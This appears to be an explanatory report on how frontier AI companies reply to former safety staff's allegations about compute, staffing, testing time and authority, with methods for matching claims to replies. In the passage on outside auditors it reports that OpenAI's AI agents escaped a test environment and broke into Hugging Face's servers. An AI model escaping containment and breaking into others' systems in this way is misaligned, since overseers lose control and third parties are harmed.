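# How AI companies rebut former employees' allegations about safety resources

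## What former employees allege about safety resources and how companies answer

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models of the day. Both employ people to keep those models from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of control. Since 2024, some of those people have left and complained publicly that safety work at their company lacked something it needed, or that the company had broken a promise about it. The company usually responds to these complaints.

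In this report, an *allegation* is a claim by a current or former employee about a company's safety resources, and a *reply* is whatever the company or its executives say publicly in answer. A *rebuttal* is a reply that disputes the allegation. Many replies don't dispute the allegation, so a reader who treats every reply as a rebuttal will think companies have denied allegations when they haven't.

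### The four kinds of safety resource

The complaints concern four different things: computing power, staff, testing time and authority.

Companies use computing power, or *compute*, to train, run and study models. Safety researchers and product teams compete for it because both need the same specialised chips. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to study how people could control AI smarter than themselves, and pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that before OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. According to Tech Brew, an April 2026 New Yorker article put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

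Staff means how many people work on safety, and which people. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI by August of that year, among them John Schulman, a cofounder. In October a second article in Fortune (2024) put the losses at around half of the company's safety-focused staff. OpenAI was by then also disbanding its AGI Readiness team and spreading the members among other teams. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for a system as capable as a person across the board.)

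Testing time is the period between finishing a model and launching it, when testers look for dangerous abilities. Testers had one week for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Sun Journal. Fortune's sources said nine days. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarised a later Financial Times report that the company had cut testing time from months to days.

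Authority is the power to delay a launch, demand more tests or stop a project, and it is the hardest of the four to see from outside. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of his post as head of Preparedness, the team that assesses catastrophic risks. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role there "who was empowered at all". Formal rules partly show who has authority. Under the framework OpenAI described on its blog in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Such a group could have plenty of staff and compute and still be overruled on every important decision.

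### Where allegations appear

The most visible form of allegation is a resignation post on X, written and signed by the departing employee alone. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, explained his exit from OpenAI in a thread on 17 May 2024, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* reprints in full. One sentence of the thread mentions compute but gives no figure. In February 2026, NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a safeguards lead at Anthropic, had posted the letter he sent to colleagues. That September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). The post drew more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Such posts tend to be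 about the direction of a whole company or the industry, and may raise resources only by implication.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, published a post when he left in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that one reason he left was the limits on what he could publish.

Everyone who signs an open letter has to agree to its text, so a small group can be more specific than a large one. VentureBeat printed the best-known letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. Of its 13 signers, 11 worked or had worked at OpenAI, according to the New York Post (2024). They asked companies not to retaliate against people who raise safety concerns and to set up an anonymous channel for raising them. These requests were more about the conditions for making allegations than about any one team. In October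 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then published a four-page letter. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, identified the letter's two main themes as the company's ability to monitor its advanced models and its dealings with outside safety auditors.

Most of the detail comes from leaks to reporters. The half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn described a compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter and a separate pool of "flex" capacity for new projects. They said that managers routinely refused the team's requests for flex capacity, and they named the executive who relayed the refusals. Leike could hardly have included this much detail in a thread. But Kahn's sources were anonymous, so readers have to trust him about who they were and how much they had seen.

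Some sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, and others because they feared losing their equity, the share in the company that makes up much of an employee's pay. Kahn reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork.

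Lawsuits are rarer. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported one by Devin Kim, an engineer who said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fired him before he was due to present safety problems with the Grok chatbot to its leaders. A plaintiff can make a complaint as long as they like, and the defendant eventually has to answer each allegation unless the case ends early.

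### Where replies appear

Executives often answer on X. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Leike first in a few sentences and then in a much longer post that he signed with Greg Brockman, the company's president. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes former employees as saying there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI. Musk answered more briefly that "everyone's job is safety", according to CryptoRank.

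A company blog post can be just as long, and more people work on it, typically policy, legal and communications staff. The company may also have been preparing it for another purpose. When Obsolete asked about the reports of shorter testing, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, published that day.

Most readers see a company's answer as a spokesperson's statement, which communications staff write for a reporter on a deadline and the reporter cuts to a line or two. OpenAI's Lindsey Held said of the GPT-4o tests that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". When Brundage left, a spokesperson said OpenAI fully supported his decision to do policy research elsewhere, according to a CNBC story that NBC DFW carried. Sometimes a manager from the relevant department answers instead. Johannes Heidecke,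 who leads OpenAI's safety systems, defended the shorter tests of 2025 as a good balance of speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder, while the company pointed to gains from automation.

Companies have the least excuse for a brief answer when they reply to legislators, because the questions arrive written and numbered. An executive also runs more risk by misleading a legislature than by misleading followers on X. In a letter of 22 July, five senators asked Altman twelve questions, the first of them about the 20% pledge (US Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the reply.

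Internal memos sometimes leak. OpenAI responded to the letter from its three former employees with a memo to staff and a public statement. An executive writing to colleagues has reason to be more exact because they already know some of the facts, though anyone who writes to thousands of employees must expect reporters to see the memo. The short public statement said that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of policy on sensitive information, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) noted that the company did not explain its reasons further.

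Companies sometimes do not reply. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, and Anthropic did not immediately respond when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked about Coxon. Anthropic's alignment lead did echo Coxon's concerns, according to the OECD's AI-written summary, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

### Why outsiders can rarely settle the matter

Outsiders usually cannot check the allegations or the replies, because companies seldom publish what they spend on safety, how many people work on it or what share of compute it receives. The senators asked OpenAI to state, if it did not plan to honour the pledge, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research. According to NDTV, Kwon wrote that the company would uphold its promise of 20% over multiple years, but that promise does not show how much of the 20% the company had already delivered.

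A published figure would not always help, because someone still has to decide what it counts. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the Superalignment team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, the company could give the team very little for three years without breaking its promise. Headcounts can be ambiguous too. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed, but a company also employs people who train its chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and the size of its "safety staff" depends heavily on whether they are included.

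Employees may not know what safety work their company is doing. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company, and that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was working on it. This makes the company's assurances harder to check, and it also means that an honest employee may be wrong about another team's work.

AI companies occasionally let in outside auditors. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models and companies' safety claims, and METR published a detailed report the following month. But METR was examining an incident at OpenAI's invitation, which is different from auditing how much a company spends on safety.

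### The main exchanges since May 2024

| Date | Company | Exchange | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Leike says his team struggled for compute; Altman and Brockman thank him and describe the company's strategy | Mowshowitz |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Anonymous sources say Superalignment never got its 20%; OpenAI does not respond | Kahn |
| June 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Thirteen people sign *A Right to Warn*; OpenAI defends its record, Google and Anthropic do not answer | New York Post |
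| July 2024 | OpenAI | Staff say managers rushed the GPT-4o tests; Held denies that the company cut corners | Sun Journal |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Five senators ask about the 20% pledge; Kwon says it stands | NDTV |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Brundage leaves and his team closes; a spokesperson supports his decision | NBC DFW |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | The Financial Times reports testing in days; Heidecke defends the balance | The Decoder |
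| April 2025 | OpenAI | Former staff describe weak authority and siloed procedures; a spokesperson describes a reorganisation | Obsolete |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Sharma resigns and posts his letter to colleagues | NE Herald |
| February 2026 | xAI | Former staff say safety is dead there; Musk says it is everyone's job | CryptoRank |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | The New Yorker reports a 1–2% compute share; a representative says of existential safety, "That's not, like, a thing" | Tech Brew |
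| June 2026 | xAI | Kim sues over his dismissal | Bloomberg |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Coxon resigns over the race to superintelligence; Anthropic does not immediately respond | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Three fired safety staff publish a letter; OpenAI says the firings were not about safety concerns | Chan |

The record mostly covers OpenAI and, to a much lesser extent, Anthropic. xAI has two rows, Google appears only as a company that did not answer, and Meta does not appear. Ranking the companies by number of rows would be a mistake, since a company may have few because its safety teams are content, few people have left them, or those who left are unwilling or not free to talk.

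### Types of reply

Suppose a former researcher writes that her team received a tenth of the compute the company had promised it. (The example is invented, as are the replies to it.)

The company might say that it strongly rejects any suggestion that it neglects safety. That is a *non-denial denial*, a statement that sounds like a denial but doesn't contradict the allegation, the tenth. The phrase dates from the Watergate scandal of the early 1970s, when Washington Post journalists used it for statements in which President Nixon's circle attacked the paper's stories without saying what was false.

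Or the company might say that it is proud of its safety record, which would fit her complaint and almost any other. A general reassurance like this is a *stock statement*. OpenAI's spokesperson answered *A Right to Warn* with one, saying the company was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk (Android Authority, 2024).

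If the company replies that it has never cut its safety budget, it has answered a *substituted claim*, one that resembles the allegation and takes its place. The researcher did not allege a budget cut, so both statements could be true, but a hurried reader may well think the reply refutes the allegation.

A company makes an *appeal to undisclosed work* when it responds to an allegation by citing projects, processes or findings that outsiders cannot inspect. For example, it might say that a former employee's team was a small part of a large research programme, most of which it cannot discuss.

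A reply can fit several types. The labels describe its wording, not the company's motive, since a company can have innocent reasons to be vague, such as protecting an employee's privacy. The labels are easiest to apply by comparing the reply with a *specific reply*, which contains a figure, a date, a document or a named decision that someone else could check. For example, a company might say that the team received 18% of its compute between January and June, and provide the allocation records.

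## Set the allegation and the reply side by side

A reader needs to know exactly what the former employee alleged to tell which type of reply the company gave. The first step is to find the full text of the allegation and the reply and compare them claim by claim, before reading other people's commentary. Jan Leike's resignation thread of 17 May 2024 and OpenAI's replies make a good first case because they are all short and public.

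### How to match claims with answers

The first step is to split the allegation into single claims. Two statements are separate claims if one could be true while the other is false. In one sentence of his thread, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that its research was getting harder to do. These are separate claims because research can get harder for other reasons, such as colleagues leaving.

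An allegation can be split into too many claims. Leike also named eight areas, from security to societal impact, that he thought deserved more of OpenAI's effort. He made the same complaint about all of them, so it is simpler to count them as one claim than as eight.

The next step is to check the reply for anything relevant to each claim and give the claim one of four marks. The last column below shows made-up replies to Leike's remark about compute.

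| Mark | When to use it | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | The company says the claim is false, or says something that cannot be true if the claim is | "The team always had the compute it asked for." |
| Conceded | The company accepts the claim, or at least its main point | "The team ran short this spring, and we should have fixed it." |
| Qualified | The company says something that limits or weakens the claim but leaves it standing | "Every research team had to wait for chips this spring." |
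| Not addressed | The company says nothing that bears on the claim | "We are proud of what the team published." |

The marks record what the company said, whether or not it is true. A company can deny a true allegation or leave a false one unanswered.

Lawyers already do much the same. In the US federal courts' rules, *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)* requires a party to "admit or deny the allegations" against it (Rule 8). OpenAI (2025) answered Elon Musk's lawsuit by reprinting his complaint one numbered paragraph at a time, with a response under each. It wrote only "Denied" under a paragraph alleging that staff were resigning largely in protest at the pursuit of profit at the expense of safety.

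No rule requires an executive posting on X to answer each allegation, so readers have to match the allegations to the replies themselves. They can't treat an unanswered allegation as an admission.

### What Leike claimed

Leike posted his thread the day after his last day as OpenAI's head of alignment. It opens with thanks and a list of his team's achievements and ends with an appeal to the colleagues he was leaving. In between, he makes seven claims, going by the full text that Mowshowitz reprints.

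Three of them are about what had happened to Leike and his team. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". Over the previous few months, his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and its research had been getting harder to do.

The other four are judgements about the company. Leike thought OpenAI should spend "much more of our bandwidth", meaning its time and attention, on preparing for the next generations of models. He was concerned that it wasn't on course to solve the problems involved. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in recent years, and that OpenAI was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of AGI.

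Only one of the seven is directly about compute, and Leike worded it cautiously. He wrote "sometimes" and did not mention the 20% pledge.

### What Altman and Brockman answered

Sam Altman replied the same day in three sentences. He thanked Leike for his work on alignment research and safety culture and said he was sad to see him go. He then wrote "he's right we have a lot more to do", said OpenAI was committed to that work, and promised a longer post.

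It isn't obvious which of Leike's claims Altman was agreeing with, because Leike had not used those words. The closest is his claim about putting much more effort into preparing for future models. "Conceded" is a fair if slightly generous label for that one, since having a lot more to do doesn't quite mean having done too little. Altman's post doesn't address the other six claims.

Brockman published the longer post on his own account on Saturday, 18 May. It runs to nearly 500 words and, as reprinted in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, thanks Leike before making three numbered points about OpenAI's record.

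The executives first said that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI, and had called for international governance before such calls were popular. This weakens Leike's view that the company was overdue in getting serious about AGI, but does not contradict it, since a company can warn the world about AGI and still be unprepared itself. At the end of the post they added that they take their role "very seriously", which is the closest either reply comes to a denial. Leike's complaint was that the company was not serious enough, so both could be right, but a reader could reasonably count the statement as a denial.

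Next they wrote that OpenAI's teams had done "a great deal of work" to release GPT-4 safely, and had kept improving the model's behaviour and abuse monitoring since then. This counts somewhat against the "shiny products" claim. But Leike was comparing safety with products, and OpenAI could have done a great deal of safety work while still putting more into products.

Their third point was that the future would be harder than the past and OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work to match. They cited the Preparedness Framework, which the company had adopted the year before. The word "keep" implies that the increase Leike wanted was already under way, so in the longer statement they took back a little of what Altman had conceded the day before.

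The rest of the post is about the systems OpenAI expected to build. Altman and Brockman thought the company could deliver them safely, but only with "an enormous amount of foundational work". Their forecast is more hopeful than Leike's and qualifies his concern about the company's direction. They also wrote that they didn't know when they would meet their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

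Some of the post doesn't respond to anything in the thread. Two sentences, for instance, are about how users will eventually use systems made up of many models and tools rather than a single chatbot. It also helps to check which claim each sentence of a reply answers, because a long reply can look thorough when much of it is about something else.

| Leike's claim | Altman, 17 May | Altman and Brockman, 18 May |
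|---|---|---|
| He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about core priorities | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| His team sometimes struggled for compute | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| His team's research was getting harder to do | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for the next models | Conceded | Qualified: it will "keep elevating" its safety work |
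| OpenAI is not on course to solve the problems involved | Not addressed | Qualified: safe systems are possible, with enormous work |
| Safety has taken a back seat to "shiny products" | Not addressed | Qualified: teams worked hard to make GPT-4 safe |
| OpenAI is overdue in getting serious about AGI | Not addressed | Qualified: it has warned of the risks for years |

Altman's short post concedes one point and does not address the other six. The longer statement qualifies four points and does not address the other three. Neither clearly denies any of them.

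The totals depend on how a reader divides the thread into claims. Someone who counted only four (priorities, compute, effort on the next models, and shiny products) would give the longer statement two "qualified" marks and two "not addressed" marks. The mark for compute would be the same.

The three claims that neither reply addresses are the ones Leike made from his own experience, about his disagreement with the leaders, his team's compute and its research. Altman and Brockman responded only to his opinions about the company, and did so by giving their own.

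### What the longer statement does with the compute claim

The statement leaves out the claim. It does not include the word "compute," the name of Leike's team, or any figure for what the company spends on safety.

Two passages are loosely related to the subject. One mentions scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check, which Leike's team had worked on. Altman and Brockman listed it among the hard problems that still needed solutions, but did not say who would work on them or how much compute those people would have. In the other, they promised to "keep doing safety research targeting different timescales". A company could keep that promise and still give its safety researchers too little compute.

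OpenAI neither denied nor admitted that Leike's team was short of compute. Jason Kwon was answering a different question when he told senators later that summer that the 20% pledge still stood, so his letter belongs in a separate table.

### The best case for the statement

Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted "to explain a bit about how we think about our overall strategy", and they did not claim to answer Leike point by point. Describing the strategy was a reasonable response, since most of Leike's thread was about the company's direction.

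They also had reasons not to discuss compute. They were writing a day after the thread appeared, about a colleague they had just thanked, and arguing over his team's allocation would have looked petty. Publishing figures might have shown competitors how OpenAI divided its chips. Leike had also given them little to correct, because every research team at a frontier company is probably short of compute at times. Even a company that treated its safety researchers generously might have seen nothing in his remark to dispute.

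This is a good defence against the charge that the executives were dodging. Its one weak point is that they introduced the statement as a response to "the questions his departure has raised", and compute was one of those questions. They could have said in a sentence that they would not discuss how the company allocated compute, and readers would then have known that the omission was deliberate.

### The Safety and Security Committee

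Ten days after the longer statement, on 28 May, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman himself. Five senior employees also sat on it, including Aleksander Mądry, then head of Preparedness, and John Schulman, the head of alignment science. The committee was to advise the full board on "critical safety and security decisions". Its first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's processes and safeguards.

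The announcement does not mention Leike, so it is not strictly a reply to him. But Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, treated it as a follow-up to his resignation and noted that Altman's place on the committee might attract scrutiny given what Leike had said. Leike had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders, and Altman, the most senior of them, would now help review the company's safeguards.

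The four marks also apply to announcements. A review of safety processes is relevant to Leike's claim that those processes had taken a back seat, but not to his claim about compute, and the announcement contains nothing about chips, budgets or the size of research teams. Morris wrote that Altman would lead "a new team with the same charge" as the one OpenAI had dissolved, but the two bodies had different jobs. The Superalignment team did research, which required a lot of compute, while the committee reviewed procedures and advised the board, which required hardly any.

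OpenAI published the results of the review on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee would become an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman was no longer a member, as Morris (2024) reported the next day in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. The employees were no longer members either. Two of the original five, Schulman and Lilian Weng, had resigned from OpenAI by mid-November, as OpenAI later confirmed in its answer to Musk.

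The new committee had more power than the old one. Together with the full board, it could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This substantially answers the complaint that products come first, if the committee is willing to use that power. OpenAI offered much less on resources. Its five areas of recommendations cover governance, security, transparency, work with outside organisations and a unified safety framework, and the only extra resource among them is more staff for round-the-clock security operations. That partly answers Leike, who listed security among the neglected areas, but the update gives no compute figure and no sign that the committee would review how OpenAI allocated its compute.

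A new body could answer a claim about resources if it controlled the budget or published the allocations. OpenAI's committee might also help indirectly, for example by delaying a launch until a safety team got the chips it needed, though outsiders could credit it for this only if they found out. The committee is still responsible for safety oversight, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed it on that basis in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, after OpenAI fired them in October 2026.

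A month earlier, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had joined OpenAI's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's 2024 recommendations don't meet that standard on compute, because they give outsiders no way to check how much the safety researchers were getting.

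### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to work from a headline or a news summary. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covered the thread on the day it appeared but left out the compute claim. It also slightly misquoted several lines, without changing their meaning. Silicon Republic quoted "sailing against the wind" and "harder and harder" but left out the words about compute between them. Anyone who relied on these articles would have had no row for compute in their table, so they could not have noticed that OpenAI had not answered the compute claim.

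Paraphrases can blur a claim as well. Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024) summarized part of the thread as a concern that OpenAI was not devoting enough "resources" to preparing for AGI, where Leike had written "bandwidth". A reader could easily mistake this summary for the claim about compute and think that Altman had conceded it.

Reporters also describe replies as stronger than they are. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes the sentence about compute, and is better than most of the coverage on that point. But it also describes Altman and Brockman as countering the criticism that OpenAI was rushing products to market, and its evidence is their remark that delays would be acceptable. That remark was about future releases, while Leike was describing the past few years. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response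 to Jan Leike's safety concerns* read the final paragraph of their response as saying that safety testing works best on actual products as developers build them. The executives had written only that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward".

Critics of a company make the opposite mistake when they overstate an allegation. Mowshowitz wrote that Leike had accused OpenAI of breaking its public compute commitments. Other sources did make that accusation, but Leike did not make it in his thread, which appears in full further down the same page. If he had, the executives' silence would have been harder to excuse, because a broken public promise is a much more serious charge than an occasional shortage.

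Mowshowitz also asked GPT-4o to look for new information in the longer statement, then dismissed the statement on the grounds that it contained nothing new. Novelty is the wrong test, because a company can refute an allegation with a figure it published a year earlier, and new information may have nothing to do with the allegation.

Another mistake is to treat Leike's whole thread as one claim. Readers who do this take Altman's "he's right" as an admission that the safety team was short of compute, or the sentence about GPT-4 as a denial of it, depending on which reply they saw. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, did distinguish between parts of the thread. He endorsed Leike's closing appeal to colleagues and said in the same post that he did not endorse the rest.

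Even a formal denial may be aimed at someone else's version of an allegation. In his lawsuit, Musk alleged that Leike had said he could no longer work at OpenAI because "safety and societal impact" had taken a back seat to shiny products. Leike had written "safety culture and processes", and had not put his reason for leaving that way. OpenAI admitted that Leike had resigned, referred the court to his post for its full contents, and denied the rest of Musk's paragraph. It was contradicting Musk's account of Leike, though a reader who saw only the denial might think it was contradicting Leike himself. Musk's paragraph did not mention compute, so OpenAI did not have to answer that claim there either.

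## Find out whether anything has been denied

"Denied" is the hardest of the four marks to give, because a spokesperson can easily write a sentence that sounds like a denial but isn't one. Two quick tests that require no knowledge of AI can help.

### The both-true test and the swap test

To apply the *both-true test*, a reader assumes that the former employee is right in every detail and then rereads the reply. If every sentence could still be true, the company has denied nothing. In the case of the invented researcher whose team got a tenth of its promised compute, the company could truthfully say "We invest heavily in safety" even if she is right. "Her team received its full allocation every quarter" would be a denial, because it contradicts her claim.

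Some replies depend on a vague word such as "careful" or "rushed". One way to test such a reply is to imagine that internal records come out the next day and confirm the allegation. If the spokesperson could still defend the reply, it was not a denial.

The *swap test* is to imagine the company's reply as a response to a different allegation, such as weak security or a chatbot that flatters its users. If the reply reads just as naturally there, it is a stock statement.

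The both-true test and the swap test can give different results. A bare "that's false" would fit any allegation, but it is still a denial, if an uninformative one, because it contradicts the allegation it answers. OpenAI's one-word answers to Musk's lawsuit were like this. A company can also reply with a fact that fits only this allegation but doesn't contradict any of it, such as that the researcher's team published a dozen papers last year. Only the both-true test settles whether the company has denied something, though the swap test helps show how closely the reply engages with the complaint.

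### The reply to *A Right to Warn*

The June 2024 letter said that AI companies have little obligation to share what they know about the risks of their systems, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. Besides an anonymous channel, it asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism and not to retaliate against employees who disclose confidential information after other routes have failed.

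OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held gave the New York Times the statement about the company's track record and scientific approach. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reprints a longer version, in which Held agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and said OpenAI would continue to engage with governments, civil society and "other communities around the world".

Everything in Held's statement could be true of a company that stops its staff from speaking. The sentence about debate comes closest to answering the letter, because the signers had asked for a culture of open criticism. But Held's list of people to engage with leaves out OpenAI's own employees, and the letter was about their freedom to speak.

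Held's statement also fails the swap test, this time with a real alternative allegation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, told the Times that he had urged Altman the year before to "pivot to safety" and put more time and resources into guarding against risks. He said Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. On the day of the letter, he also posted that it seemed "foolish to put so few resources into preparing". Held's statement addresses neither Kokotajlo's complaint about resources nor the letter's complaint about confidentiality, so it would fit either equally well.

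Google's spokesman declined to comment on the letter, and Mowshowitz preferred that. A refusal to comment is at least clearer, because nobody can mistake it for a denial.

One OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, did dispute the letter. He told the signers that they were making "a serious error" because the policy they wanted would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they saw fit. He also wrote that people at the leading labs had always been free to voice worries about AGI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information private. That is hard to reconcile with the signers' claim that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing concerns. Achiam's post was not a company statement, but it shows that OpenAI could have contradicted the letter without revealing confidential information.

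Achiam may have been wrong, since Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had asked him to sign one of its agreements not to criticise the company. But Achiam's claim was definite enough for readers to compare with Kokotajlo's experience, which they could not do with the company's expression of pride in its record.

### The reply about GPT-4o's safety tests

The Washington Post's July 2024 story, reprinted in the Sun Journal, relied on three people familiar with the testing. They said some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet a May launch date its leaders had set. One said the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process."

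Held said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and, in the same sentence, that "we recognize the launch was stressful for our teams". She also said the company had tested the model extensively, inside and outside OpenAI, had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would give the process more time in future.

"Didn't cut corners" certainly sounds like a denial, so it is worth trying against each claim separately:

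- **The tests took a single week.** Both could be true, since a company can complete every step of its process in a week if the process sets no minimum.
- **Staff felt pressure to hurry.** Both could be true, and a "stressful" launch is what one would expect if staff were under pressure.
- **OpenAI planned the party before it had the results.** Held's quoted remarks do not touch on this.
- **"We basically failed at the process."** Here there is a conflict. Someone could argue that the team took every step and did some of them badly, but most readers would hear a contradiction, and "denied" is a fair mark.

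Held disputed her critics' conclusion but not their facts. OpenAI did not deny testing the model in a week.

The statement does better than the June one on the swap test. Its claim that the company hadn't cut corners would not answer a letter about confidentiality agreements, though it would fit a hurried launch of any model. The remark about multimedia features applies only to this launch, and outsiders could check which features were missing.

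### A real denial in the same story

The Post also spoke to a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who asked for anonymity because the information was sensitive. He confirmed that the evaluations took one week and said this was enough time to complete them. "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]," he told the paper.

He then explained why. He had realised that time would be short, so in April he talked to company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as the model was ready. It lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it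 would have limited time to analyse the results.

This counts as a denial under the both-true test. The Post reported that many employees were dismayed that OpenAI treated its testing protocol as an afterthought. If the team had rehearsed for weeks and spent that much on evaluators, the protocol was not an afterthought, so one side must be wrong. The fallback plan may also answer the complaint about the party, though nobody in the story makes the connection. With a tested version in reserve, OpenAI could expect to launch something in May whatever the final tests showed.

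The reply is also too specific to answer any other allegation. Several people could have contradicted it, including Murati, the members of the advisory group and perhaps the Post's own sources. Held's phrase about corners gave them much less to contradict.

The representative also conceded that the team had been rushed. He called the timing "squeezed", said it was "just not the best way to do it", and recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." But he disputed that the tests had suffered.

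His denial still isn't proof. He was defending his own team's work, his anonymity protected him from embarrassment if he was wrong, and whether a week was "sufficient" is partly a matter of opinion. Readers would need the test records to settle it.

### The reply to David Robinson

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. On 3 October 2026 he explained his resignation in an Atlantic article, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and should put more emphasis on safety expertise and research before developing more capable systems. He thought OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to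 achieve the level of care" it needed. His complaint is about safety resources, mostly time and expertise, but it is broad.

A spokesperson told Reuters that OpenAI was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". If "making sure" means that OpenAI has succeeded, the statement contradicts Robinson's belief that capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to align AI with human values. If it means that OpenAI is trying, both could be right. The spokesperson could claim the weaker meaning if an inquiry later sided with Robinson, so it is safer to mark this "qualified" than "denied".

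The spokesperson added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". This is also compatible with Robinson's account, since OpenAI decides when it needs to slow down. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, gave evidence for the spokesperson's claim, noting that OpenAI had that week shelved the launch of a model called Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests.

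The cancelled launch is a point in OpenAI's favour, but it doesn't refute Robinson. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that a single mistake could not lead to disaster. A model that fails its tests shortly before launch may show that the company's checks work, that it is moving too fast, or both.

Under the swap test, the sentence about pausing would fit a complaint about speed from staff at almost any frontier company, but it would make no sense as an answer to *A Right to Warn*.

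### Sharma and Hitzig

Both tests need an allegation, and in February 2026 it was easy to see allegations where there were none. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI "loud quitting" within a week, and CNN (2026) described a wave of researchers and executives raising the alarm as they left. A reader of these round-ups might wrongly assume that all the companies faced complaints about safety resources.

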